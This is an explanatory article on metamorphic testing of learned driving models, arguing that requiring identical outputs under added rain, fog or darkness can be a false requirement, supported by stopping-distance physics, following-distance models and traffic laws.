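# When correct driving changes with conditions: false invariance requirements in tests of driving models

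## Testing a driving model without knowing the right answer

A learned driving model is a program that turns sensor readings into driving decisions. It learns to do this from recorded examples of driving rather than following rules that engineers wrote. One of the cheaper ways to test such a model is to take a recorded scene, alter it by adding rain or fog or by darkening it, run the model on both versions and compare the outputs. Very often the test requires the outputs to match. The general method, called metamorphic testing, dates from 1998, and researchers have applied it to driving models since at least 2017.

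### What goes in and what comes out

Inputs vary widely between driving models. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists camera images, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), the car's own motion, detailed maps, route commands and, in some recent systems, instructions in ordinary language. The output may be a steering angle and a throttle setting, a series of points for the car to drive through, or a set of possible paths with a probability for each.

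Driving models range from end-to-end to modular designs. In an end-to-end model, engineers train everything between sensor and driving output together. Early ones only mapped a single camera image to a steering angle. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain from cameras to controls with one neural network, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). In the older modular design, a perception module finds the objects in view and gives each a class (car, cyclist, pedestrian), a position and a velocity, usually with a confidence score. A prediction module forecasts where those objects will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

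The line between the designs has blurred. Guan and colleagues point out that many influential end-to-end systems keep internal maps and object lists, and train them to serve the final plan. Testers need to know which quantities a system exposes, because a test can compare only those. A camera-to-steering network outputs one steering value per image and no speed, so a tester can't check whether the car would have slowed for fog.

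### The oracle problem

An ordinary software test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether the output for a given input is correct. This is easy for a program that sorts a list. For many programs, though, an oracle does not exist or is impractical to use, and software engineers call this the oracle problem.

The right answer is especially hard to specify for driving. A driverless car is required, roughly, to read its sensors, recognise the road and the traffic, predict what others will do, and control the vehicle without a human. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Datamorphic Testing* that nobody can refine such a requirement into the detail an engineer would need to check results. Even for a single image there is seldom one right answer. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability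 Approach*, note that a range of behaviours may be acceptable in a given situation, and that human experts sometimes disagree about the correct manoeuvre in a new one. *DeepTest* (2017), an early study of steering networks, makes the same observation about steering angles. The right answer can also depend on information outside the image, such as the route. The same view of a junction calls for different steering depending on whether the route goes straight on or turns left.

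Recordings of human drivers are of limited help in judging a model's steering. A log contains the steering angle that one person chose at one moment, which is one of several acceptable answers. An image altered to add snow has no recorded angle of its own, because no one drove that road in those conditions.

### Relations in place of answers

A tester who doesn't know the right output for a given input can still check whether two outputs are consistent with each other. Suppose a tester has a program that computes sines and no table of sines to check it against, but knows that sin(x) = sin(x + 2π) for every x. The tester runs the program on 1.2 and then on 1.2 + 2π, which is about 7.483. If the program returns 0.932 for the first and 0.871 for the second, at least one of the outputs is wrong.

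Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing* with examples of this sort, including a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Confirming that a route is the shortest is hard in a large network, but the program should report the same distance in both directions. Chen and colleagues note that this check does not apply when the network contains one-way links, because the two distances can then correctly differ. Testers therefore need to know which inputs the relation holds for.

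*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in four steps: obtain an original input (the source case), transform it into a new input (the follow-up case), run the program on both, and check whether the outputs stand in the required relation. A machine can do all of this in bulk. Applying five transformations to a thousand recorded frames gives five thousand tests, and no person has to label any of them.

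*AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is a system that derives such tests for driving models from traffic rules. In one example, the source case is a recording of a car approaching an intersection. An image-editing model adds a red light at the roadside to make the follow-up case, in which the driving model should go more slowly than it did in the source case. The tester does not need to know the correct speed in either case.

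### A necessary property, and no more

A statement of how a correct program's outputs on related inputs must relate to each other is a metamorphic relation. Zhu and colleagues define it by an implication: if program P is correct on the inputs x₁, …, xₖ, then the relation M(x₁, …, xₖ, P(x₁), …, P(xₖ)) holds. Most relations in use have two parts,

V(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R(P(x₁), P(x₂)),

where V is a condition on the inputs (the second image is the first with a red light added, say) and R is a condition on the outputs (the second speed is lower). When V includes a test on the driving scene itself, such as "the car is approaching an intersection", that part is a context condition.

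Testing uses the contrapositive of the definition. If V holds and R fails, then P was wrong on at least one of the two inputs. The relation does not show whether P was wrong on the original image, the altered image, or both.

This inference is valid only if R is a necessary property of correct behaviour. A theorem guarantees this for the sine function, but there is no such theorem for driving, so a tester has to get the relation from a traffic rule, from physics or from judgement about what good drivers do. Strictly, a relation that a correct program sometimes breaks is not a metamorphic relation. In practice, people use the term for whatever relation they have written down, whether or not it is sound.

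It is harder to ensure that a property is necessary when there are several right answers. Suppose that any steering angle between 2 and 5 degrees keeps the car safely in its lane on some bend, and that slightly blurring the image doesn't change this range. A correct model could output 2 degrees for the sharp image and 5 for the blurred one. Agreement to within 3 degrees is therefore a necessary property here, but exact equality is not, even though the road and the proper way to drive it are the same in both images.

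Satisfying metamorphic relations is also necessary but not sufficient for correctness, as *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing models that learn by trial and error, warns its users. A program that should compute sines but computes cosines instead passes the test sin(x) = sin(x + 2π) for every x, because the cosine repeats at the same interval. It fails a second relation, sin(−x) = −sin(x), but a program that returns zero for every input passes both. Similarly, a network that always steers straight ahead satisfies any requirement that steering stay the same. *Testing Context-Sensitive Middleware-Based Software Applications* (Tse, Yau and colleagues, 2004) acknowledges that passing every metamorphic test does not establish correctness, and notes that all testing has this limitation.

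### Invariance, equivariance and direction

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, a study that put synthetic snow and rain into road images, give a general equation that covers many relations:

p(f(i)) = g(p(i)).

Here p is the correct program, i is the source case, f is the change to the input, and g is the change that should follow in the output.

A relation is an invariance relation when g leaves the output unchanged, as in the sine example, where f adds 2π. In *MarMot*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) required a lane-keeping network to give almost the same steering angle after they slightly darkened the camera image. They tuned the darkening to stay within what the network ought to tolerate, so that limit is part of the relation.

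When g is some other fixed operation, the output changes in step with the input, as in sin(−x) = −sin(x), and the relation is called equivariance. The same *MarMot* study mirrored the camera image left to right and expected the steering angle to change sign. If the network steers 8 degrees to the right on the source image, it should steer 8 degrees to the left on the mirrored one. If it steers only 5 degrees to the left, the discrepancy is 3 degrees. The relation assumes that the camera is in the middle of the car and that the car is keeping its lane. It fails for overtaking, which drivers can usually do on one side only. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) notes that mirroring can also make text in the image unreadable, such as the word "Slow" painted on a road.

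A directional relation requires only that the output move in one direction, by an unspecified amount, rather than satisfy an equation. The red light at the intersection is an example. Language-model tests are divided in the same way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which proposed a checklist of behaviours for these models, separates invariance tests from "directional expectation" tests. Neither kind needs labelled data.

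Testers combine different kinds of relation in the same study. Yousefizadeh and colleagues took eleven relations from earlier studies to compare two versions of a driving system in a simulator. Five are directional and require a lower speed, for instance when a pedestrian appears ahead, when day turns to night or when sunny weather turns to rain. The other six require the steering to stay unchanged while the car avoids an obstacle, even though something about the car or the other road users has changed. A directional relation is in one way weaker than an equation, since a car that slows by a trivial amount for a red light still satisfies it. But it has the advantage of detecting a model that ignores the change altogether, which would pass an invariance test.

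### False alarms and missed faults

The following table distinguishes the two ways a test can go wrong. Each test uses two runs, so "correct" means that both outputs were correct, and "wrong" means that at least one was not.

| | Test passes the pair | Test flags the pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour correct** | Correct pass | **False alarm** |
| **Behaviour wrong** | **Missed fault** | Fault found |

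The definitions follow *GenMorph* (2023), in which Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues describe a program they built to search for metamorphic relations automatically. They wanted relations with no false alarms and as few missed faults as possible. The two targets differ because any single relation will miss some faults that other relations can catch, whereas someone has to spend time investigating each false alarm.

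A necessary relation cannot produce false alarms, so a false alarm is evidence against the relation. The *GenMorph* paper gives the example of a program that raises a number k to the power e, with a relation requiring the result to change whenever e drops by one. The relation looks safe when k is 2, 3 or 10, but a correct program violates it when k is 1, because 1⁸ and 1⁷ are both 1. A tester who never tried 1 would continue to trust the relation.

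One of the six steering relations in the simulator study seems to have the same problem. It requires a car avoiding an obstacle to keep the same steering when the obstacle's size changes. But a careful driver might well steer wider around a lorry than around a motorcycle, and a test that applied the relation strictly would flag this as an error.

Widening a test's tolerance can reduce false failures, but it can also hide real faults. In *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022) flew pairs of simulated drones between points 100 metres apart and back, and required the times in the two directions to agree within 3 seconds. One run failed because it took about 7 seconds longer. The logs recorded a drone pausing at a waypoint, apparently because the computer was overloaded. The researchers widened the tolerance to 10 seconds and saw no further failures,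 but the wider tolerance would also pass a real navigation fault that delayed a drone by 9 seconds.

Missed faults are harder to notice. If a model overlooks a pedestrian in both the clear image and the foggy one, its outputs match and it passes the invariance test. Results from Ayerdi and colleagues' *MarMot* system, which checks relations while the vehicle is moving and raises a warning when the outputs disagree too much, give some measure of how many faults can be missed. On a small physical vehicle, it detected at most 65 per cent of the external disturbances (such as image noise, fog or a covered lane line) that sent the vehicle off its track, and in a simulator at most 54 per cent. It did much better with faults inside the network, such as those from mislabelled training data, detecting up to 100 per cent on the physical vehicle and 88 per cent in the simulator.

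A false invariance requirement is an invariance relation that a correct driver would sometimes break. Blanket invariance means imposing such a relation on every scene and every output, whatever the conditions. A correct driver probably would not keep steering, speed, following distance and confidence all the same when rain, fog, darkness or an obstruction enters the scene, so a test needs to specify which outputs should stay fixed and in which driving situations.

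## The rule that steering must stay the same in any weather

Two studies of steering networks, *DeepTest* and *DeepRoad*, appeared at software-engineering conferences a few months apart in 2018. Both added bad weather to recorded road images and treated the original steering angle as still correct. Testers have since used the same rule, sometimes for outputs other than steering.

### Rain and fog in *DeepTest*

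Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built *DeepTest* because driverless cars were crashing in unusual conditions. One of their examples, reported in 2014, is a car in a Hyundai competition that crashed during testing in the rain after its sensors missed lane markings, street signs and even pedestrians. Real footage of such conditions is expensive to collect and label, so the researchers altered ordinary footage instead. Their rule was that the steering should stay much the same when the weather or lighting in a picture changed.

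The researchers tested three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in a competition run by the online-education company Udacity. Each network takes camera images and returns a steering angle of up to 25 degrees either way, scaled to between −1 and 1. Some alterations to the images were simple, such as blurring, brightening and slight rotation. To simulate rain and fog, the researchers stacked Photoshop filters on the original image. They also ran a guided search for combinations of alterations that would activate as many of a network's neurons as possible.

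Their first version of the relation required the angle to be identical before and after. They relaxed it because a car can safely tolerate small variations, and used this test instead:

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig.

Here θ̂ᵢ is the angle the human driver chose when the camera recorded image i, θₜᵢ is the network's output for the altered version of that image, and MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images. The tester chooses λ. Rambo's MSE_orig was 0.05, so with λ = 5 the right-hand side is 0.25. The test then flags any output that differs from the human's angle by more than 0.5, or 12.5 degrees on the 25-degree scale.

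The test assumes that the human's steering angle remains correct when rain or fog is added to the image. This isn't quite an invariance relation, because the test never compares the network's two outputs for the same scene. If the human steered 2 degrees to the left and Rambo gives 15 degrees to the left for both the clear image and the foggy one, the test flags the case even though the two outputs agree.

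With λ = 5, Tian and colleagues reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours.

| Alteration | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | All three | Of which false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 |
| Guided combinations | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 |
| **Total** | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 | 130 |

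(The paper's text swaps the rain and fog counts, but both of its tables list them as given here.) Rain and fog make up 82 per cent of the total, and a single network, Rambo, in fog makes up 65 per cent. This may be because Rambo works from the differences between successive frames, which fog makes fainter.

The rain count depends heavily on the tolerance. It falls from 6,133 at λ = 1 to 63 at λ = 10, whereas the fog count falls only from 9,018 to 2,801. Many of the foggy images therefore produced errors so large that they would still be counted after a moderate change in the tolerance.

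The last column comes from the researchers' own review. They all looked at the flagged images and agreed that the network's output was safe in 130 of them, about 2 per cent. They describe such inspection as "subjective and approximate". It also covered only steering, because the networks produced no other output. The low figure is fair evidence that the rule was seldom wrong about steering on these roads, but it doesn't show how often a similar rule would be wrong about speed.

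### The exemption for rain and fog

Tian and colleagues knew that some alterations change the right answer. If a tester rotates an image by 30 degrees, the road in it points somewhere else and the human's angle no longer applies. They therefore kept a simple alteration only if it satisfied

|MSE_(trans,param) − MSE_orig| ≤ ε,

which means that the network's average error on images altered in this way had to stay close to its average error on the originals. The counts in the table use ε = 0.03. They did not apply this filter to rain and fog, on the ground that these effects "should produce same outputs as original images".

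The exemption is partly reasonable. Average error can jump because the right answer has changed or because the network handles the alteration badly. The filter discards the alteration in either case. If applied to fog, it could have discarded the failures the researchers wanted to find, and figures from a retraining experiment in the same paper suggest that it would have. Before retraining, Epoch's error was 0.10 on the original images, 0.13 with rain and 0.18 with fog, so fog would have been well over the 0.03 limit. But with rain and fog exempt, no step in the procedure checks whether the right answer stayed the same.

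This is a fairly modest assumption for steering, but the paper also describes the idea more broadly. One example of a relation in its introduction is that "a car should behave similarly under different lighting conditions", which covers more than steering. The researchers acknowledge as a limit of the study that a complete driving model must also brake and accelerate, which theirs did not, but they say their techniques should be "readily applicable" to those outputs too.

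Taken literally, this turns a rule about steering into a requirement that all of the network's outputs stay the same. Suppose the formula used the human's speed instead of the human's steering angle, with a tolerance of less than 10 metres per second. A network that slows from 25 metres per second to 15 when fog appears would fail the test, and one that stays at 25 would pass.

A milder reading is possible, because the techniques in *DeepTest* include the image effects and the guided search as well as the relation, and the paper's conclusion recommends "customizing the transformations and metamorphic relations" when adapting the tool to other systems. A tester who followed that advice could write a relation that requires speed to fall in fog. Reusing the existing formula unchanged, however, would still produce the test that treats slowing down as an error.

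### Generated snow and rain in *DeepRoad*

Zhang and colleagues objected to the pictures in *DeepTest* but kept the rule. They pointed out that real fog gets thicker with distance, while the fog in *DeepTest* was a dimmed image mixed with smoke. The rain was lines drawn over a dry scene, without the blur of a wet windscreen or lens. When a network steers wrongly on such an image, it is hard to tell whether the network or the image is at fault.

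For *DeepRoad* they trained an image-generating network on sunny road footage and on YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain, 1,000 frames of each. It could then redraw a sunny frame as a snowy or rainy one. Their relation, for every image i and every weather change τ, is

DNN(τ(i)) = DNN(i),

where DNN is the steering network. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues call exact equality "too strong to be practical". They counted a frame as inconsistent only when the two angles differed by more than an error bound, which they varied from 10 to 40 degrees. Unlike the formula in *DeepTest*, this needs no human label. It compares the network with itself, so it is an invariance relation in the full sense.

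| Weather | Network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

All three networks came from the Udacity competition. In rain, Autumn's count is 5,279 frames at every bound, so the steering angle changed by more than 40 degrees in each of those frames. Careful driving in the wet can't explain a change that large, so a test that exposes it is useful.

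What went wrong with Autumn is less clear. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it does worse because it has no memory of earlier frames. The images may also be partly to blame. Autumn steers from optical flow, the apparent motion between successive frames, and the generator redraws each frame separately, so the redrawing may create motion that real rain would not. The researchers warn that the generator can lose objects such as cars and trees. They also say that they tested steering, not speed adjustments, although elsewhere they state the relation for "driving behaviors" in general.

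The second half of the published paper fits poorly with this relation. It describes a safeguard for use on the road, which measures how far an incoming image is from the training images. Beyond a threshold, the system does not steer and advises the human to take over. One reason the researchers give is that snow can hide lane markings. At a threshold of 2.5, the safeguard rejected all of the real rainy images they tried, 85 per cent of the snowy ones and 21 per cent of the sunny ones.

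In heavy snow, the relation requires the same steering as in sunshine, while the safeguard usually requires the system not to steer at all. The two can coexist, since the relation is a laboratory test of the network and the safeguard protects a car in traffic. But a system with the safeguard built in would often respond to snow by handing over control, which the relation does not allow as a correct response.

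### Darkness, and darkness with rain

Ao and Pan (2021), in *SMET*, extended the rule to night. They ran three steering networks on 1,000 pairs of images each and allowed the steering angle to change by up to 5 degrees. Turning day into night broke the rule in 13.5 to 17.3 per cent of pairs, depending on the network. Adding rain as well raised this to 45.5 to 47.1 per cent.

Ao and Pan take the increase as evidence that complex scenes are better for finding faults. The counts alone don't show this, because two alterations also give the image generator two chances to spoil the picture. They are careful about individual cases, though, saying that a violation implies only a potential error and that a fault detected this way may be merely "suspicious".

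The same study used different rules for networks that output speed. Adding a pedestrian to the road was supposed to lower the speed, but it failed to do so in 74 to 78 per cent of cases. Changing the buildings beside the road was supposed to leave the speed within 1 metre per second of its original value, and 14 to 20 per cent of cases broke that rule. Ao and Pan set no weather rule for speed, although they had the models to test one.

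### Why the rule is plausible

The best argument for the rule is that a road doesn't change shape when it rains. To follow a bend of radius R at low speed, a car with a distance L between its axles needs to turn its front wheels by roughly L/R radians, a formula that doesn't include rain, fog or darkness. For a car with L = 2.7 metres on a bend of radius 100 metres, that is 0.027 radians, or about 1.5 degrees.

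The way testers make the images also supports the rule. Adding streaks to a recorded frame is an image change, which alters only the pixels, whereas a scene change alters the road, the air or the light that the pixels show. The road in the recording is still dry, and the human's recorded steering angle did keep the car on it. A network that swerves because of the streaks has probably learned to rely on something other than the shape of the lane. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) reason similarly in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, saying that a well-trained lane-keeping system should attend to the road and not to the background.

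This reasoning works well for a lane-keeping network on a fixed route, when the lane is visible and the tyres grip. At higher speeds the tyres slip sideways a little, so the steering angle needed for a bend depends on speed and grip as well as the bend's radius. Baresi and colleagues kept fog, dust storms and night among their 52 test conditions but left out snow. They were unwilling to make *DeepRoad*'s assumption there, because the change in friction might call for a different steering angle than on the same road in sun. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, also describe the rule in *DeepRoad* as an assumption that the weather changes keep the original meaning of the scene for the network.

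### Weather invariance in 2025 and 2026

Image generators have made weather changes much easier to produce. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found 91 studies that used generative models to test driving systems, and the number of publications is clearly rising. Some recent work still requires outputs to stay the same in altered weather.

In *AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) proposed changing the weather only within a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to work. Within that domain, the path the system extracts and the objects it detects may change only within a tolerance. This restriction excludes weather the system was never meant to handle, but it still allows ordinary rain, in which the system is meant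 to drive more slowly.

*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), by the same researchers, tests a version of this rule on a steering network of NVIDIA's DAVE-2 design, using recordings of crashes in the Udacity simulator. One of its relations adds snow to the image while keeping the direction of the lane. The steering output must stay close to the original, even though the snow hides part of the road. The researchers treated each violation as a warning of a crash. The snow relation caught 141 of 196 crashes, and 72 of its 213 warnings were false alarms.

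These results are better evidence for the rule than a count of inconsistencies because they compare violations with what happened to the car. They show that unstable steering under added snow is a useful warning sign, but they don't show that correct driving requires steering to stay the same. By this measure, a third of the warnings were wrong.

Other testers apply weather invariance to perception. *TigAug* (2025) tests models that detect traffic lights, and requires their detections to stay consistent when the weather or camera effects change. This requirement is easier to defend than one on driving actions, because rain doesn't change a traffic light's color or position.

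Liang and colleagues test speed differently. In their system, a language model writes each relation from a traffic rule. The system can change the weather in a scene to rain, and it takes the expected behaviour, such as slowing down, from the rule.

Some tests measure what happens to the car instead of comparing outputs. Baresi and colleagues fed altered images to four lane-keeping systems while a simulator carried out the steering commands on the original road. In 108 simulations, they counted 600 failures in which a car left its lane or hit something. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026) run each traffic scenario twice, once normally and once with errors in the car's perception that stand in for conditions such as fog, rain or night. They then compare collisions, near misses and perception faults.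 They do not require equal speed in both runs, so a car does not fail merely for slowing down in the second.

A study can also require equal speed without stating it. *Drive&Gen* (2025) uses generated video to change the weather in a driving scene, and scores a planner by the average distance between its planned positions and those in the recorded trajectory. With generated rain, the error rose by about 1 to 2 per cent on each of three measures. The paper attributes this to the extra uncertainty of bad weather, which may make forecasting slightly less accurate. But a trajectory gives a position for each moment, so it fixes the car's speed as well as its path. A planner that sensibly slowed down for the rain would fall behind the recorded car and score worse.

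## When rain, darkness or a blocked view calls for slower driving and wider gaps

When a tester adds rain to a recorded scene and the planner falls behind the recorded car, the planner may be driving worse than the person did, or it may be slowing correctly for the wet road. To tell which, the tester needs to estimate how much slower a correct driver would go. Mechanics gives a rough estimate for rain, fog and darkness. A blocked view is harder because the estimate depends on what the driver may assume about people out of sight.

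### Stopping within the visible road

A driver who can't be sure that the road ahead is clear should be able to stop within the part they can see. Stopping has two stages. First the driver notices the obstacle and reacts, which takes a time t. The car keeps its speed v meanwhile and covers a distance v·t. Then the brakes work. The tyres can push against a level road with a force of at most μmg, where m is the car's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and μ is the friction coefficient, a measure of grip. Dividing by the mass gives a maximum deceleration of μg, and a car slowing at that rate from speed v stops after v²/(2μg). The rule is therefore

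v·t + v²/(2μg) ≤ s,

where s is the sight distance, the length of road ahead that the driver or sensor can see well enough to react to.

With a reaction time of 1 second, a car moving at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) travels 25 metres before it starts to brake. If the friction coefficient μ is 0.7 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one, the car then needs 45.5 metres to stop on the dry road and 79.6 on the wet one, for totals of 70.5 and 104.6 metres. To stop within 70.5 metres on the wet road, it would have to drive at about 19.9 metres per second (72 km/h). These values for reaction time and μ are plausible, though real grip varies with the tyres, the surface and the depth of water.

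Solving the rule for v gives the highest speed that a sight distance allows:

v_max = −μgt + √((μgt)² + 2μgs).

| Sight distance | Highest speed, dry road | Highest speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 46.0 m/s (166 km/h) | 35.9 m/s (129 km/h) |
| 100 m | 30.8 m/s (111 km/h) | 24.4 m/s (88 km/h) |
| 50 m | 20.2 m/s (73 km/h) | 16.3 m/s (59 km/h) |
| 30 m | 14.6 m/s (52 km/h) | 11.9 m/s (43 km/h) |

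Rain reduces μ and, if heavy, s as well. Fog and darkness mainly reduce s. On an unlit road at night, the sight distance is roughly as far as the headlights reach. *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) quotes, as a possible basis for tests, some German advice to drive more slowly at night because you can't see as far and have less time to stop.

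The rule sets only a maximum speed. A car doing 90 km/h on a wet road with 200 metres of clear view is well below its maximum of 129 km/h, so the rule doesn't require it to slow down. If fog then cuts the view to 50 metres, the maximum drops to 59 km/h and the car must slow by about a third.

Official figures suggest that the formula, if anything, underestimates stopping distances. Bison Futé, the French government's traffic information service, gives dry-road stopping distances of 28 metres at 50 km/h and 78 metres at 90 km/h, while the formula gives 27.9 and 70.5 metres. A separate Bison Futé leaflet, *Respecter limitations de vitesse et distances de sécurité*, warns that stopping distance practically doubles on wet ground. The values above lengthen it by only about half at 90 km/h, and doubling it would take a friction coefficient of about 0.27. How much a car should slow down is therefore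 quite uncertain even in a simple case, though it clearly should slow down whenever the ceiling falls below the speed it was doing.

### The gap to the car in front

A car following another can stay closer than its own full stopping distance, because the car in front also needs some distance to stop. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) worked out how close in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They were at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules that engineers can check a car's decisions against.

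For following distance, they consider a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes some time to respond and may even be accelerating during that time, and it then brakes less hard than the car in front. The smallest gap that avoids a collision is

d_min = [v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)]₊.

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at no less than b_r, and the front car brakes at no more than b_f. The bracket with the plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

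For illustration, suppose both cars are doing 25 metres per second, ρ is 1 second and a is 2 metres per second squared. On a dry road, let b_r be 6 and b_f be 8 metres per second squared. The four terms are 25, 1, 60.8 and 39.1 metres, so the gap must be at least 47.7 metres, or 1.9 seconds at that speed. If rain halves both braking rates, the minimum gap grows to 69.4 metres, or 2.8 seconds. If the car in front has better tyres and can still brake at 8 while the car behind can brake at only 3, the minimum gap is 108.4 metres.

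A driver can respond to this by dropping back to 69.4 metres, which takes about 22 seconds at 1 metre per second slower than the car in front, and then continuing at 25 metres per second. Alternatively, if the traffic as a whole slows to about 18.8 metres per second, a gap of 47.7 metres is enough again. Two correct drivers could therefore have quite different speeds in the same rain, so a test that measures speed without the gap can't show whether either has adjusted properly.

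Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also require a car whose gap has become too short to react within the response time ρ, then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. They prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than b_f. The proof also requires that the rear car can brake at b_r. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, no car can brake harder than about 3.9 metres per second squared, so the guarantee no longer holds if b_r stays at its dry-road value of 6. They note that the values can differ for wet roads, ice and snow, but leave the numbers to regulators.

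They don't want regulators simply to choose the most cautious values. A driver who assumed that the car in front could brake infinitely hard would have to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar point about a stopped car hidden by the car in front. A follower who allowed for one would need a gap as long as their own braking distance, about 45 metres at 30 metres per second with very good brakes, and they note that motorway drivers commonly keep much less. RSS lets the follower assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. It is therefore more permissive than the stopping rule, which would require the follower to be able to stop within the gap if the car in front blocks the view.

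### What a parked van can hide

A van parked at the roadside may make a lower speed correct, because a pedestrian could step out from the area it hides. This is true even though the van doesn't change the tyres' grip or the view straight down the lane, and a perception module could report the same cars and pedestrians in the same places as before, plus the van.

How much lower can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose the car will pass the van with c metres between them, and a pedestrian walks out from in front of the van at speed w. From the moment the pedestrian comes into view, they take τ = c/w seconds to reach the car's path. If the car is far enough away at that moment, it can stop in time. If it is very close, its front has already passed before the pedestrian gets there. The dangerous distances are those in between, and there are none if the stopping distance is no longer than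 the distance the car covers in τ seconds:

v·t + v²/(2μg) ≤ v·τ, which gives v ≤ 2μg(τ − t).

In this example, the pedestrian walks at 1.5 metres per second and an automated car reacts in half a second. If the car leaves 2 metres between itself and the van, τ is 1.33 seconds and the highest safe speed is 11.4 metres per second (41 km/h) on a dry road or 6.5 (24 km/h) on a wet one. If it leaves only 1 metre, τ is 0.67 seconds and the dry-road limit drops to 2.3 metres per second (about 8 km/h). So if the other lane is clear, a good driver might well steer away from the van in addition to slowing down. The steering should then change too, even though the road has the same shape.

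The calculation is crude because it ignores injuries from walking into the side of a passing car and assumes that no part of the pedestrian is visible over or under the van. Full caution can also require very low speeds. If a child runs out at 3 metres per second, τ halves and the limit drops back to 8 km/h, even with 2 metres of room. Few drivers pass every parked van that slowly, and a street full of parked vehicles would become almost unusable if they did.

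Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject full caution for this reason. In their example, a building at a junction hides the main road from a driver on the side road. If the driver assumes that a hidden car could be coming at any speed, they can never pull out. Under RSS, the driver instead assumes that hidden vehicles stay within a range of speeds that depends on the place and on who has right of way. The driver then approaches slowly enough that no vehicle within that range could put them in a dangerous situation.

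For a pedestrian behind a parked car, RSS goes further and lets the driver assume that nobody will jump out into the car's path, so an RSS car in the van example might slow down very little. But the same paper gives pedestrians priority on ordinary residential streets and says that vehicles there must be cautious, so the assumption can't be equally safe everywhere. RSS is also a model of responsibility, so a car can satisfy it and still hit a child, as long as the car isn't responsible for the accident under the model's rules. A tester who wants careful driving could reasonably require a lower speed than RSS does, but would have to decide how likely a hidden pedestrian is and how fast one may move.

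German law is worded more strictly, at least for children, older people and people who need help. Drivers must rule out any danger to them, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. At a junction with a blocked view, a driver who has to give way may edge forward carefully until they can see.

### What traffic law requires

Several countries tie speed directly to rain or visibility. Germany's road traffic regulations (*Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*, Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013) come close to stating the stopping rule. They require drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road they can see. Where the road is so narrow that drivers might endanger oncoming vehicles, they must be able to stop within half that stretch, since the oncoming driver needs the other half. With 50 metres of view on a wet road, the half-distance requirement lowers the maximum speed from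 59 km/h to about 38 km/h.

Service-Public's *Speed at the wheel*, the French government's guide for drivers, lists separate speed limits for rain by type of road. China's regulations implementing its Road Traffic Safety Law use three bands of visibility on motorways, and the UK's Highway Code advises on the gap between vehicles.

| Country | Condition | Requirement or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Visibility under 50 m in fog, snow or rain | At most 50 km/h, or slower if necessary |
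| France | Rain or other precipitation | Motorways 110 km/h instead of 130; roads with a central divider 100 instead of 110 |
| France | Visibility under 50 m | At most 50 km/h on every road |
| China | Motorway visibility under 200 m | At most 60 km/h, with a gap of at least 100 m |
| China | Motorway visibility under 100 m | At most 40 km/h, with a gap of at least 50 m |
| China | Motorway visibility under 50 m | At most 20 km/h, and leave by the nearest exit |
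| UK | Wet road | At least double the usual two-second gap |

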